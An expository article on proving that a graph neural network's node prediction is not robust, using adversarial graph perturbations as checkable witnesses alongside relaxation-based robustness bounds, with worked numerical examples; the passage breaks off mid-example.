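# Certifying that a graph neural network's prediction is not robust, with adversarial examples as proof

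## Node classification and changes that can flip a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. For each node, it computes an output from the node's own data and the data that nearby nodes pass along the edges. Typical uses are sorting scientific papers by topic, detecting fraud and scoring customers for credit. A GNN's prediction for a node is non-robust if some change to the graph, within limits fixed in advance, makes the network output a different class for that node. One such change proves that the prediction is non-robust, because anyone can run the network on the altered graph and check the output. Proving a prediction robust is harder because the claim covers every change within the limits, and there are usually far too many to try.

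The first attacks date from 2018. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) altered edges and words in citation graphs until the model misclassified a chosen paper. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) caused errors in both node and graph classifiers by altering only edges. In 2019, two papers gave certificates that prove robustness for some nodes and non-robustness for others. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) covers changes to node attributes, and *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) covers changes to edges.

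### Predicting the topic of a paper

In a citation graph of a few thousand machine-learning papers, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each node has one attribute per word of a fixed vocabulary, which is 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Some papers have a class label, such as "theory" or "probabilistic models", and node classification means predicting the labels of the others. Labels can be scarce. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, which on one graph with three classes came to 60 labels for 19,717 papers. Training on so few labels works because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so the citations give information about a paper's class beyond what its words give.

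Three citation graphs recur in experiments on certificates. Cora-ML has 2,995 papers, 8,416 edges, 2,879 attributes per paper and 7 classes. Citeseer has 3,312 papers but only 4,715 edges, with 3,703 attributes per paper and 6 classes. PubMed is by far the largest, with 19,717 papers and 44,324 edges, but it has just 500 attributes per paper and 3 classes. Other versions circulate under similar names. Kipf and Welling's "Cora" is a different graph of 2,708 papers, and Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers.

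Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, the table whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and $X$ for the table of attributes, one row per node. A GNN works by message passing. In every layer each node takes in the current vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own and passes the result through a learned transformation. Dai and colleagues write this as one general update rule, which different GNNs fill in differently. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses a weighted sum:

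$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(0)}$ is node $v$'s row of $X$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one, since the node counts itself. Training sets the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$. The function $\sigma$ is normally ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. If $\hat A$ is the matrix that holds all the degree-based weights, the usual two-layer model is

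$$F(A,X) = \hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat A X W^{(0)}\big)\,W^{(1)},$$

with one row per node and one column per class. The entries of $F$ are logits, the raw class scores. A softmax function turns each row into probabilities, but it keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit is the prediction and one can leave the softmax out.

### How an edit elsewhere reaches the target

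The target node is the node whose prediction is being examined. After one layer, its vector depends on its neighbours, and after two layers, it also depends on their neighbours. Changing a nearby node can therefore change the target node's prediction, whereas altering one photograph does not change a trained image classifier's prediction for another.

Suppose a GCN has a single layer without ReLU and two classes, and each paper's words give it a score of +1 if they indicate "probabilistic models" and −1 if they indicate "neural networks". The target paper scores +1. It has two neighbours, one scoring +1 and one scoring −1, and neither has any other links. The target's own score has weight 1/3 and each neighbour's has weight $1/\sqrt 6 \approx 0.408$, so the total is 0.333 + 0.408 − 0.408 = 0.333, and the prediction is "probabilistic models". Deleting the one word that gives the first neighbour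 its +1 lowers that neighbour's score to 0. The total becomes 0.333 − 0.408 = −0.075, so the prediction flips to "neural networks" even though the target paper's words and links are unchanged.

Adding an edge can also flip the prediction. Suppose the target in the original graph is linked to a fourth paper, which has a score of −1 and no other links. The target's own weight falls to 1/4 and each neighbour's to $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.354$, so the total becomes 0.250 + 0.354 − 0.354 − 0.354 = −0.104. The new edge changed every weight in the sum, which is part of why edge changes are harder to analyse than attribute changes.

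Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, which are the ones an attacker can manipulate. In a direct attack, they are the same node. In an influencer attack, the attacker can't manipulate the target and manipulates other nodes instead. For example, a fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts might use them to change the classification of an account he doesn't control. If the edges are fixed, distance limits what the attacker can do. In a two-layer network, changing the attributes of nodes more than two hops from the target has no effect on its prediction, so Zügner and Günnemann remove those nodes from the graph before they certify the target. An attacker who can add edges can bring distant nodes within range.

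### Margins and budgets

Let $y^*$ be the reference class of the target $t$, usually the class that the network predicts on the unaltered graph, though some authors take the true label. For a rival class $y$, the margin is

$$m_y(A,X) = F(A,X)_{t,y^*} - F(A,X)_{t,y}.$$

The reference class scores higher than the rival if the margin is positive, and lower if it is negative. The totals in the invented case were margins of this kind.

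An attacker with no limits could rewrite the whole graph and flip almost anything, so a statement about robustness is always relative to a set of admissible perturbations. For images the customary limit is a small tolerance on the pixel values. Words are present or absent, and as Zügner and Günnemann point out, a tolerance below 1 would then rule out every change. They count changes instead. With $\tilde X$ for the altered attributes, their admissible set is

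$$\mathcal X_{q,Q}(X) = \big\{\tilde X \in \{0,1\}^{N\times D} : \|\tilde X - X\|_0 \le Q,\;\; \|\tilde X_n - X_n\|_0 \le q \text{ for every node } n\big\},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes, $D$ the number of attributes, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries, here the flipped words. $Q$ is the global budget, for the whole graph, and $q$ the local budget, for any one node. Their experiments set $q$ to 1% of the vocabulary: roughly 29 words on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. At $Q = 12$, the value for which they trained their more robust networks, the local budget therefore has an effect only on PubMed. On the other two graphs an attacker may spend all 12 changes on a single paper.

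For edges, Bojchevski and Günnemann mark some existing edges as fixed, $E_f$, and some pairs of nodes as fragile, $\mathcal F$. The attacker can switch a fragile pair on or off. If every existing edge is fragile and nothing else is, he can only delete; if every existing edge is fixed and absent ones are fragile, he can only add. The admissible edge sets are

$$\big\{\tilde E = E_f \cup \mathcal F_+ \,:\, \mathcal F_+ \subseteq \mathcal F,\;\; |\tilde E \,\triangle\, E| \le B,\;\; |\tilde E^v \,\triangle\, E^v| \le b_v \text{ for every node } v\big\}.$$

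The symbol $\triangle$ gives the edges that occur in exactly one of the two graphs, so the global budget $B$ limits how many edges can change in total. Edges are directed in this model, and the local budget $b_v$ limits how many edges starting at $v$ can change.

Budgets of this sort limit only the number of changes. Zügner and colleagues also wanted the changes to escape notice, so they rejected any edit that visibly shifted the distribution of node degrees or added a word to a paper if that word rarely appears with the words already there. Dai and colleagues allowed edge changes only between nodes a few hops apart, reasoning that befriending someone with no mutual friends looks suspicious. A proof that a prediction is not robust to one set of allowed changes also holds for any set that contains it, whereas a proof of robustness carries over only to subsets.

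### The worst-case margin

Let $\mathcal P$ stand for whichever admissible set is in force. The worst-case margin of the target is

$$m^*(t) = \min_{y \ne y^*}\;\; \min_{(\tilde A,\tilde X)\in\mathcal P}\; \big[F(\tilde A,\tilde X)_{t,y^*} - F(\tilde A,\tilde X)_{t,y}\big].$$

The inner minimum is over graphs and gives the margin under the change that most favours one given rival class. The outer minimum is over rivals and gives the smallest of these margins, so Cora-ML, which has seven classes, requires six inner problems per node. If $m^*(t)$ is positive, the reference class keeps the largest logit under every change within the attacker's budget, and the prediction is robust. If it is negative, at least one admissible perturbation puts a rival ahead, and the prediction is non-robust. If it is zero, the worst case is a tie, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks it.

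A single admissible perturbation with a negative margin proves that the minimum margin $m^*(t)$ is negative. Such a perturbation is a witness to non-robustness, provided that the exact network confirms the flip. Positive margins at some perturbations, however many, do not prove that the node is robust. That requires a positive lower bound on the minimum, which usually comes from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more than the original and so cannot have a higher minimum. If the bound is negative and no witness has been found, the node is undecided. For a conventionally trained GCN on Citeseer at $Q = 12$, Zügner and Günnemann proved fewer than 20% of the nodes robust and two thirds non-robust, leaving about a sixth undecided. On Cora-ML, they proved just under 55% robust and a quarter non-robust.

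Computing the minimum directly is rarely feasible. If a Cora-ML paper has 30 papers within two hops, including itself, those papers have 30 × 2,879 = 86,370 attribute entries, and there are more than $10^{50}$ ways to flip 12 of them. There are $2^{|\mathcal F|}$ edge configurations before any budget applies, and $|\mathcal F|$ is about nine million if every pair of nodes in Cora-ML is fragile.

If the logits were linear in the attributes, the worst case would be easy to find despite the large number of possible changes. Each flipped word would shift the margin by a fixed amount whatever else changed, so one could rank the words and take the worst 12 that the local budgets permit. Zügner and colleagues built their attack on a simplified network without ReLU for this sort of reason. In the full network, a hidden unit with negative input outputs zero, so flipping a word may have no effect by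 itself but a large effect once another flip has made the unit's input positive. This makes the margin a non-convex function of the attributes, and a search that improves the attack one step at a time can get stuck well short of the worst case.

Gradients are an especially poor guide to the effect of changing an edge. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient for individual entries of the adjacency matrix with the real change in the loss, the two often disagreed, sometimes in sign. However, for a family of models built on PageRank, a measure of how often a random walk visits each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann can compute the exact minimum efficiently when the only budgets are local. Adding a global budget makes the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general.

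### Changes before and after training

All of this holds the network's weights fixed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey of the field, cover attacks with and without fixed weights in one formula:

$$\min_{\hat G}\; \mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

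Here $\hat G$ is the altered graph, $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, and $G'$ is the graph used to train the network's weights $\theta^*$. In an evasion attack, $G'$ is the clean graph, so the alteration comes after training and does not affect the weights. In a poisoning attack, $G' = \hat G$, so the network trains on altered data and its weights depend on the alteration. An attacker can poison training labels as well as attributes and edges.

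The distinction is blurred on graphs. In the usual transductive set-up, the unlabelled nodes are already in the graph during training, so editing a test node also edits the training data. Zügner and colleagues therefore considered fixed weights unrealistic and reported most of their results after retraining. They allowed as many changes as the target has neighbours, plus two. On Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly after training on the clean graph and 1% after direct attacks. Influencer attacks through five neighbours left 67% correct. Their objection to fixed weights is weaker when a trained network is put into use and the graph keeps changing afterwards, as a social network does.

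Checking an evasion witness takes one run of a fixed network. For poisoning, the worst-case margin is a minimum over altered datasets, with the network retrained on each one. Checking a poisoning witness therefore requires retraining on the altered data, and the result may depend on the random starting weights. Both 2019 methods take a trained network as given, so their certificates concern evasion.

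## What a witness proves and how to check it

With the network's weights fixed, one witness proves that a prediction is not robust. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) warn in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that failing to find an attack does not imply robustness. A failed search would have to cover every admissible perturbation to prove that.

### Three papers and three words

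Suppose three papers all cite one another: a target $t$ and its neighbours $u$ and $v$. Each paper has two neighbours and also counts itself, so every GCN weight is $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 3} = 1/3$. The network has one layer without ReLU and two classes, and the vocabulary has three words. Subtracting the rival's learned weights from those of the reference class leaves one margin weight per word: 3, −3 and 1.5. A constant term, the bias, contributes −0.2. If the attributes are $t=(1,0,1)$, $u=(1,0,0)$ and $v=(0,1,1)$, the margin on the clean graph is

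$$\tfrac13\big[(3+1.5) + 3 + (-3+1.5)\big] - 0.2 = 2 - 0.2 = 1.8.$$

Because the model is linear, flipping an attribute always shifts the margin by the same amount:

| Paper | Flip word 1 | Flip word 2 | Flip word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = (1,0,1)$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $u = (1,0,0)$ | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| $v = (0,1,1)$ | +1 | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose instead that the attacker can make at most one change per paper. If only one change is allowed in total, there are ten graphs to try, including the unaltered one. The smallest margin among them is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the prediction is robust. If two changes are allowed in total, there are 37 graphs, and four of them have a margin of −0.2. Each of these four has one change in $t$ and one in $u$, to either word 1 or word 2. Any one of these witnesses, such as the graph with word 1 deleted from both papers, proves that the prediction is not robust. Someone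 who tests ten of the 37 graphs at random has a 27% chance of missing all four witnesses and seeing only positive margins.

### Bounds from below and above

On real graphs, practical methods bound the worst-case margin from both sides instead of trying every perturbation. Let $L_y$ be the minimum of a relaxed problem for the rival class $y$. Then, for every admissible candidate $(\tilde A,\tilde X)\in\mathcal P$,

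$$\min_{y\ne y^*} L_y \;\le\; m^*(t) \;\le\; \min_{y\ne y^*} m_y(\tilde A,\tilde X).$$

The right-hand inequality holds because $m^*(t)$ is the minimum over all admissible perturbations, so no single perturbation can give a lower value. Zügner and Günnemann prove the left-hand inequality for their relaxation, which lets each hidden unit take a range of values instead of one. The relaxed problem allows the perturbation that attains the true minimum, together with the hidden values the network computes for it, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher.

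A positive lower bound on the margin gives the verdict "robust", and an admissible candidate with a negative margin gives "non-robust". Otherwise the node is "undecided", meaning that the prediction is either robust or not, but the search has not established which.

In the example with three papers, suppose the global budget is one, and someone computes a lower bound by ignoring it and keeping only the limit of one change per paper. The bound is then 1.8 − 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.7. The prediction is robust, so no witness exists, but the bound is too loose to prove robustness. Anyone who had not tried all ten graphs would have to leave the node undecided. Ignoring the local budget instead gives a bound of 0.8, which proves the prediction is robust.

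A proof of robustness also requires a positive lower bound against every rival class, while a witness has to put only one rival ahead. In *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) ran their exact verifier, RobLight, on the nodes of a Cora graph, with attacks that delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges. When RobLight checked one preselected rival per node, 84% of the cases it solved were robust, compared with 63% of those it solved when it checked every rival.

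The number of undecided nodes depends on the bound, the search and the software. Zügner and Günnemann left at most 30% undecided at any budget on their three citation graphs. In *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation with Polyhedra*, Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024) found a fault in the original code that made it less able to refute robustness, so it probably missed witnesses for some of those nodes. On PubMed, repairing the fault cut the undecided share, summed over global budgets from 1 to 50, from 9.60 to 5.81, an average drop from about 19% to about 12%. The lower bounds stayed the same, so the whole gain came from additional witnesses.

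### Checking a candidate

A candidate becomes a non-robustness certificate once it passes five checks.

1. Make sure that the altered graph can exist. Where attributes record the presence of words, each must be 0 or 1, and an edge is either there or not. Relaxed problems can have fractional solutions. Removing word 1 from $t$ completely and nine tenths of it from $u$ gives a margin of −0.1, but no paper contains a tenth of a word. Liu and colleagues let attributes take any real value within a range, so for their attribute attacks this check asks whether each value lies in its range.

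2. Count the changes from the original graph, both in total and at each node. Deleting word 1 from $t$ and adding word 2 to $t$ also gives a margin of −0.2, but it breaks the limit of one change per paper. For directed edges, the count depends on the attack model. Bojchevski and Günnemann count a changed edge at the node where it starts, and Liu and colleagues count it at the node where it ends. Three new edges from three different papers into the target therefore use one unit of local budget at each of the three papers under the first rule, and three units at the target under the second.

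3. If any edges changed, recompute the degree-based weights. Take the earlier case of a target that scores +1 and has two neighbours, one scoring +1 and one scoring −1. Deleting the edge to the first neighbour seems to leave 0.333 − 0.408 = −0.075, a flip. But the target now has one neighbour fewer, so both remaining weights rise to 1/2, and the true margin is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The same issue arises in networks that average over neighbours, because the number to divide by changes. Liu and colleagues make that number a variable in their constraints for this reason.

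4. Run the exact trained network on the altered graph. A relaxed version won't do, and neither will a simplified model that helped to find the candidate. Dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, must be off.

5. Compare the target's logits. The margin must be negative against at least one rival. A third class may have the highest logit of all, but the prediction has still changed.

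These checks work whether the candidate came from a relaxed problem, a gradient or a guess. A bug in the search can cause it to miss a witness, but no false witness can pass all five checks. Proofs of robustness are harder to check. When comparing tools, Lu and colleagues left out one configuration of SCIP-MPNN, an older exact verifier, because it can report that a problem has no solution when it has one. In robustness checking, a solution is an attack, so this error would cause a non-robust node to be reported as robust, and no single run of the network would reveal the mistake. Some solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, but Liu and colleagues note that RobLight cannot. Running both kinds of method on the same node is still a useful test of the software, because if a node has both a robustness certificate and a witness that passes the checks, the certificate is wrong.

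### Reference class, ties and rounding

Zügner and Günnemann allow the reference class to be either the predicted class or the true label, as do Bojchevski and Günnemann. With the predicted class, the clean margin is positive except in a tie, and a witness is an altered graph that changes the prediction. With the true label, a node that the network already misclassifies has a negative margin on the clean graph, so the clean graph is itself a witness. Zügner and Günnemann's conventionally trained GCN classified only 67% of the unlabelled papers on Citeseer correctly, so with true labels a third of those papers would be non-robust at budget zero.

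A perturbation can also turn a wrong prediction into a right one, so a flip isn't necessarily an error. If the true class of $t$ is the rival, deleting word 1 from $t$ and $u$ corrects the network's mistake. This deletion is a witness when the reference is the predicted class, but not when it is the true label, because the margin then rises from −1.8 to 0.2.

A check needs a convention for ties, where a rival class scores the same as the predicted class. Changing the bias in the three-paper example from −0.2 to 0 makes the clean margin 2 and the worst-case margin with two changes exactly 0. Both 2019 papers leave this case unresolved. GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, searches for a graph in which some rival scores at least as high as the predicted class, so a tie counts as an attack. Lu and colleagues require the reference class to score at least as high as every rival, so a tie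 counts as robust. The two tools could therefore return opposite results on the same node even if neither has a bug. Prediction software usually picks the first tied class in its list, which may agree with either convention. A strictly negative margin counts as an attack under both conventions.

Rounding can also make near-ties unreliable. In the common 32-bit number format, values between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, and adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits. A computed margin of −0.000001 between two logits of that size may therefore be only rounding error. One can repeat the run at higher precision, or accept a witness only if its margin is below zero by more than the largest possible error. A lower bound just above zero needs the same care before it counts as a proof of robustness.

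### What carries over to other budgets

Since a witness also holds for larger budgets and a robustness certificate for smaller ones, the two together bracket the smallest budget that flips the prediction. Fix the local budget, and let $Q_{\min}$ be the smallest global budget at which some admissible perturbation flips the prediction. If $Q_{\mathrm{cert}}$ is the largest global budget with a robustness certificate and $Q_{\mathrm{wit}}$ is the number of changes in the smallest known witness, then

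$$Q_{\mathrm{cert}} < Q_{\min} \le Q_{\mathrm{wit}}.$$

For each of the three papers, the certificate proves that no single change flips the prediction, and the witness flips it with two changes. So $1 < Q_{\min} \le 2$, and the smallest budget that flips the prediction is exactly two.

The upper end depends on how many changes the witness uses, regardless of the search's budget. A search with a budget of 12 may return a witness that uses only five. Some of those changes may not be needed for the flip, so it is worth undoing them one at a time and rerunning the network. Suppose a witness with three changes deletes word 1 from $t$ and $u$ and word 3 from $v$, for a margin of −0.7. Restoring word 3 to $v$ leaves a margin of −0.2, so the prediction is still flipped with two changes. Restoring word 1 to $u$ instead would have raised the margin to 0.3 and undone the flip.

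Two settings can also overlap without either containing the other. With a local budget of one and a global budget of five, an attacker can change five papers once each. With both budgets at three, he can't make five changes, but he can change one paper three times, which exceeds the first setting's local budget. A robustness certificate for either setting therefore does not prove robustness in the other. A witness from one setting is also valid in the other if its changes, per paper and in total, are within the other setting's budgets.

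On conventionally trained networks, the largest global budget at which Zügner and Günnemann could prove a node robust averaged 16.4 word changes on Cora-ML, 6.8 on Citeseer and 5.8 on PubMed. These are lower bounds, and an exact verifier can find the true values. Lu and colleagues call the largest safe global budget the robustness radius, which is $Q_{\min}-1$. They used the verifier RobLight to compute it for a four-layer network on a Cora graph with 2,708 nodes, allowing only edge deletions. For 580 nodes the radius was zero, so deleting one well-chosen edge changes the prediction. Another 349 had a radius of one, and the highest radius found was seven, for a single node. RobLight classed 1,447 nodes as robust and ran out of time on 17.

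### One node at a time or many at once

If ten nodes each have a witness that uses two changes, two changes may still not be enough to flip all ten. The witnesses may alter different parts of the graph, and combining them could take up to 20 changes. Even a larger budget may not be enough, because a change that lowers one node's margin can raise another's. For example, if two neighbouring papers belong to opposite classes, deleting a word that supports the first paper's class makes that paper easier to flip and the second one harder.

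Chen and colleagues distinguish a single-node attack, in which the attacker can choose a new perturbation for each target, from a collective attack, in which one perturbed graph has to serve for all of them. Write $r_i(\tilde X)$ for 1 if node $i$ keeps its prediction under the altered attributes $\tilde X$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $n$ nodes,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\tilde X\in\mathcal P} r_i(\tilde X) \;\le\; \min_{\tilde X\in\mathcal P} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i(\tilde X).$$

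The left side is the share of nodes that are robust when attacked one at a time. The right side is the share that keep their predictions under the worst single perturbation. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because the attacker must use the same perturbation for all nodes instead of choosing a new one for each.

A collective certificate is a lower bound on the right side. A certifier can compute it from each node's largest certified budget. A perturbation can flip node $i$ only if more changes than that budget fall within the node's reach, so the certifier works out how many nodes' budgets an attacker could exceed at once. If the ten nodes have separate neighbourhoods and a certified budget of one each, two changes can exceed the budget of only one node. At least nine of the ten therefore keep their predictions, although none of them is robust on its own. On Citeseer, Chen and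 colleagues found that above 150 word changes, neither of the methods they compared could prove any node robust individually, but the collective certificates still guaranteed that some nodes would keep their predictions at 1,000 changes.

Running the network on one altered graph and counting the predictions that changed gives an upper bound on the collective share. In the three-paper example, all three papers take the same average, so the witness against $t$ also flips $u$ and $v$. For the PageRank-based models of Bojchevski and Günnemann, with local budgets only, one altered graph is the worst case for all nodes that share both a predicted class and a rival class. On Cora-ML, 42 altered graphs, one for each ordered pair of different classes, would cover every node. But the graphs for different pairs can conflict, so these witnesses do not show that one perturbation flips all the non-robust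 nodes together.

### Why a witness can be hard to find

Deciding whether an admissible attack exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed attack is quick to check, but an efficient method for deciding every case would also efficiently solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution. Lu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for robustness by translating the subset-sum problem into a graph. The subset-sum problem is to decide whether any numbers in a given list of positive whole numbers add up to a chosen total.

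The puzzle of choosing numbers from 3, 5 and 8 that add up to 11 can be turned into an attack on a graph neural network. The target node has four incoming edges, from nodes with the attributes 3, 5, 8 and −11, and the attacker may delete up to three of these edges. The network adds the incoming attributes to get a sum $S$. It gives class 1 a constant score of 1/2 and class 2 the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(S)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-S)=|S|$. On the clean graph $S = 5$, so class 2 wins. Since $S$ is a whole number, class 1 can win only if $S = 0$. The attacker cannot delete all four edges, so the edge from −11 has to stay and the numbers that stay with it must add up to 11. Deleting the edge from 5 leaves 3 + 8 − 11 = 0, and the remaining numbers 3 and 8 solve the puzzle. The same two-layer network works for any list of numbers, so the difficulty does not come from the size of the network.

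Every non-robust prediction thus has a short proof that is quick to check, though finding it may take exponential time in the worst case. Robust predictions may not all have such proofs. If they did, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked proofs, and most researchers believe that the two classes differ. Some robust nodes do have short proofs, including any node for which a relaxed bound is positive. But unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, any efficient method will leave some nodes undecided.

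The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary citation graphs may contain few of them. In the Cora test with every rival class, RobLight solved all but six of 10,832 combinations of node and budget, taking an average of 0.22 seconds for each one it solved.

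## Finding attribute changes from a relaxed problem

Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 method gets a lower bound on the worst-case margin and a candidate witness from the same calculation. It replaces the GCN's margin with a linear function of the attributes that is never higher than the true margin, then ranks the words to find the flips that lower this function the most. If the function is still positive after those flips, the prediction is robust. If it is negative, the flips are a natural candidate to test on the exact network.

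The edges and trained weights stay fixed. The steps below apply to a GCN with one hidden layer, like the one in the paper's experiments, and handle one rival class at a time.

### From the network to a linear program

Zügner and Günnemann keep only the attributes of papers within two hops of the target and the matching entries of $\hat A$. They compute the degree-based weights on the full graph before cutting it down, so the smaller network gives exactly the same logits for the target. With 32 hidden units per node, the logits of a target with five neighbours depend on 6 × 32 = 192 hidden values, counting the target's own.

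Let $z_{uj}$ be the input to hidden unit $j$ at node $u$. The margin against a rival class $y$ is then

$$m_y(\tilde X) = \beta + \sum_{u,j} w_{uj}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_{uj}(\tilde X)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the difference between the two classes' biases, and $w_{uj}$ combines the degree-based weight between $u$ and the target with the learned weights of the second layer. A unit pushes the prediction toward the reference class if $w_{uj}$ is positive and toward the rival if it is negative. Every $z_{uj}$ is linear in the attributes, so only the ReLUs prevent us from ranking the words.

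The relaxation needs a range for each $z_{uj}$. Flipping word $d$ of paper $n$ can raise $z_{uj}$ by

$$\hat A_{un}\big((1-X_{nd})\,[W_{dj}]_+ + X_{nd}\,[W_{dj}]_-\big),$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix of the first layer, $[w]_+ = \max(w,0)$ and $[w]_- = \max(-w,0)$. In other words, the input rises if the attacker adds a missing word with a positive weight or deletes a present word with a negative one. To get the upper bound $S_{uj}$, take the $q$ largest rises at each paper, keep the $Q$ largest of those overall, and add them to the clean value. The largest falls give the lower bound $R_{uj}$ in the same way.

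Each bound in the first hidden layer is as tight as possible, because some admissible set of flips attains it. But a single set usually can't attain all the bounds at once. For later layers in deeper networks, Zügner and Günnemann combine the ranges of the earlier units as if every unit could reach its worst-case value at once, which makes the bounds looser.

If $R \ge 0$, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if $S \le 0$, it outputs zero. Neither case needs any relaxation. If the range includes both signs, the relaxed problem lets the unit's output $h$ take any value that satisfies

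$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}.$$

On a plot of $h$ against $z$, these values fill a triangle with corners at $(R,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(S,S)$. The triangle is the convex envelope of the ReLU over the range, the smallest region that contains the ReLU's bent line and every straight segment between two points on that line. Wong and Kolter had used the same triangle for ordinary neural networks in 2018.

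The word attributes must also be relaxed, so that each can take any value from 0 to 1. The budgets then limit the total size of the changes instead of their number, so half-deleting two words counts the same as deleting one. The objective and all the constraints are now linear, which makes the problem a linear program, and standard solvers can find its exact minimum.

Suppose that only two hidden units affect a target's margin, which is $m_0 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. On the clean graph, $z_1 = z_2 = -1$, so the margin is $m_0$. The attacker can flip one word. Flip $a$ raises $z_1$ by 2, flip $b$ raises $z_2$ by 2, and flip $c$ lowers both by 1. The true worst-case margin is $m_0 - 1$, which the attacker reaches with either $a$ or $b$, because each raises one unit's input to 1.

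In the relaxed problem, each input ranges from −2 (after flip $c$) to 1, so the upper edge of the triangle is $(z+2)/3$. After flip $a$, the first unit outputs 1, as it does in the exact network. But the other unit, whose input is still −1, can output 1/3 in the relaxation instead of 0, and the margin falls to $m_0 - 4/3$. No mixture of partial flips gives a lower value, because the two outputs add up to at most $(z_1+z_2+4)/3$ and one flip can't raise $z_1+z_2$ above zero.

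The gap of 1/3 comes from flip $c$, which is useless to the attacker. Without it, the inputs would range from −1 to 1, the upper edge would be $(z+1)/2$, and the relaxed minimum would equal the true minimum.

### Why any dual value is a lower bound

The linear program for a single Cora-ML target can have more than 80,000 attribute variables, and each node needs a separate program for every rival class. Zügner and Günnemann considered general-purpose solvers too slow for this and worked instead with the dual, a maximisation program built from the same numbers as the original minimisation program. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints (a feasible point) has a value no higher than the original program's minimum, so one can stop at any feasible point and still have a valid lower bound.

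For a GCN with one hidden layer, it is easy to see why. Replace each ReLU whose input can have either sign by a straight line, chosen so that the margin can only fall:

- If $w_{uj}$ is negative, a larger output lowers the margin. Use the upper edge of the triangle, $S(z-R)/(S-R)$, which is never below the ReLU within the range.
- If $w_{uj}$ is positive, a smaller output lowers the margin. Use the line $\Omega_{uj}z$ for any number $\Omega_{uj}$ between 0 and 1. This line is never above the ReLU, whether $z$ is positive or negative.

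The result is a linear function $\ell_\Omega(\tilde X)$ that is at most $m_y(\tilde X)$ for every admissible $\tilde X$. The score of a flip is the amount by which it lowers this function, or zero if it doesn't lower it:

$$\Delta_{nd} = \max\big\{0,\; \ell_\Omega(X) - \ell_\Omega(X \text{ with entry } (n,d) \text{ flipped})\big\}.$$

To find the worst flips within the budgets, keep the $q$ highest scores at each paper, then the $Q$ highest of those overall, and drop any that are zero. If $P$ is the set of flips that remain, the dual value is

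$$g(\Omega) = \ell_\Omega(X) - \sum_{(n,d)\in P}\Delta_{nd}.$$

Because $\ell_\Omega$ is linear, $g(\Omega)$ is its exact minimum over the admissible set. The true margin is never below $\ell_\Omega$, so $g(\Omega)$ is a lower bound on the margin for every choice of $\Omega$ between 0 and 1. A poor choice weakens the bound, and the best choice gives the minimum of the linear program.

The dual in the 2019 paper has two further kinds of variable, $\rho$ for the global budget and $\eta_n$ for the local budget at node $n$. Zügner and Günnemann prove that once $\Omega$ is fixed, sorting the scores gives the best values of both. That leaves only $\Omega$ to optimise, which can be done by gradient ascent. They offer a default, $\Omega = S/(S-R)$, which is the slope of the triangle's upper edge. With this default, the bounds against all classes take roughly as much computation as running the sliced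 network once per class.

In the example with flips $a$, $b$ and $c$, both hidden units have weight −1, so both use the upper edge and there is no $\Omega$ to choose. On the clean graph, each line equals 1/3 and the linear function equals $m_0 - 2/3$. Flips $a$ and $b$ each raise one input by 2 along a line of slope 1/3, so both score 2/3. Flip $c$ would raise the margin, so it scores zero. With one flip allowed, the dual value is $m_0 - 2/3 - 2/3 = m_0 - 4/3$, which equals the relaxed minimum.

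Zügner and Günnemann also state, as a theorem, that letting attributes be fractions never lowers the relaxed minimum. Their argument is that the linear program always has an optimal solution made of whole flips. A small case contradicts the theorem. Let $x$ be one attribute that the attacker may flip, and let the margin be

$$m_0 + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1).$$

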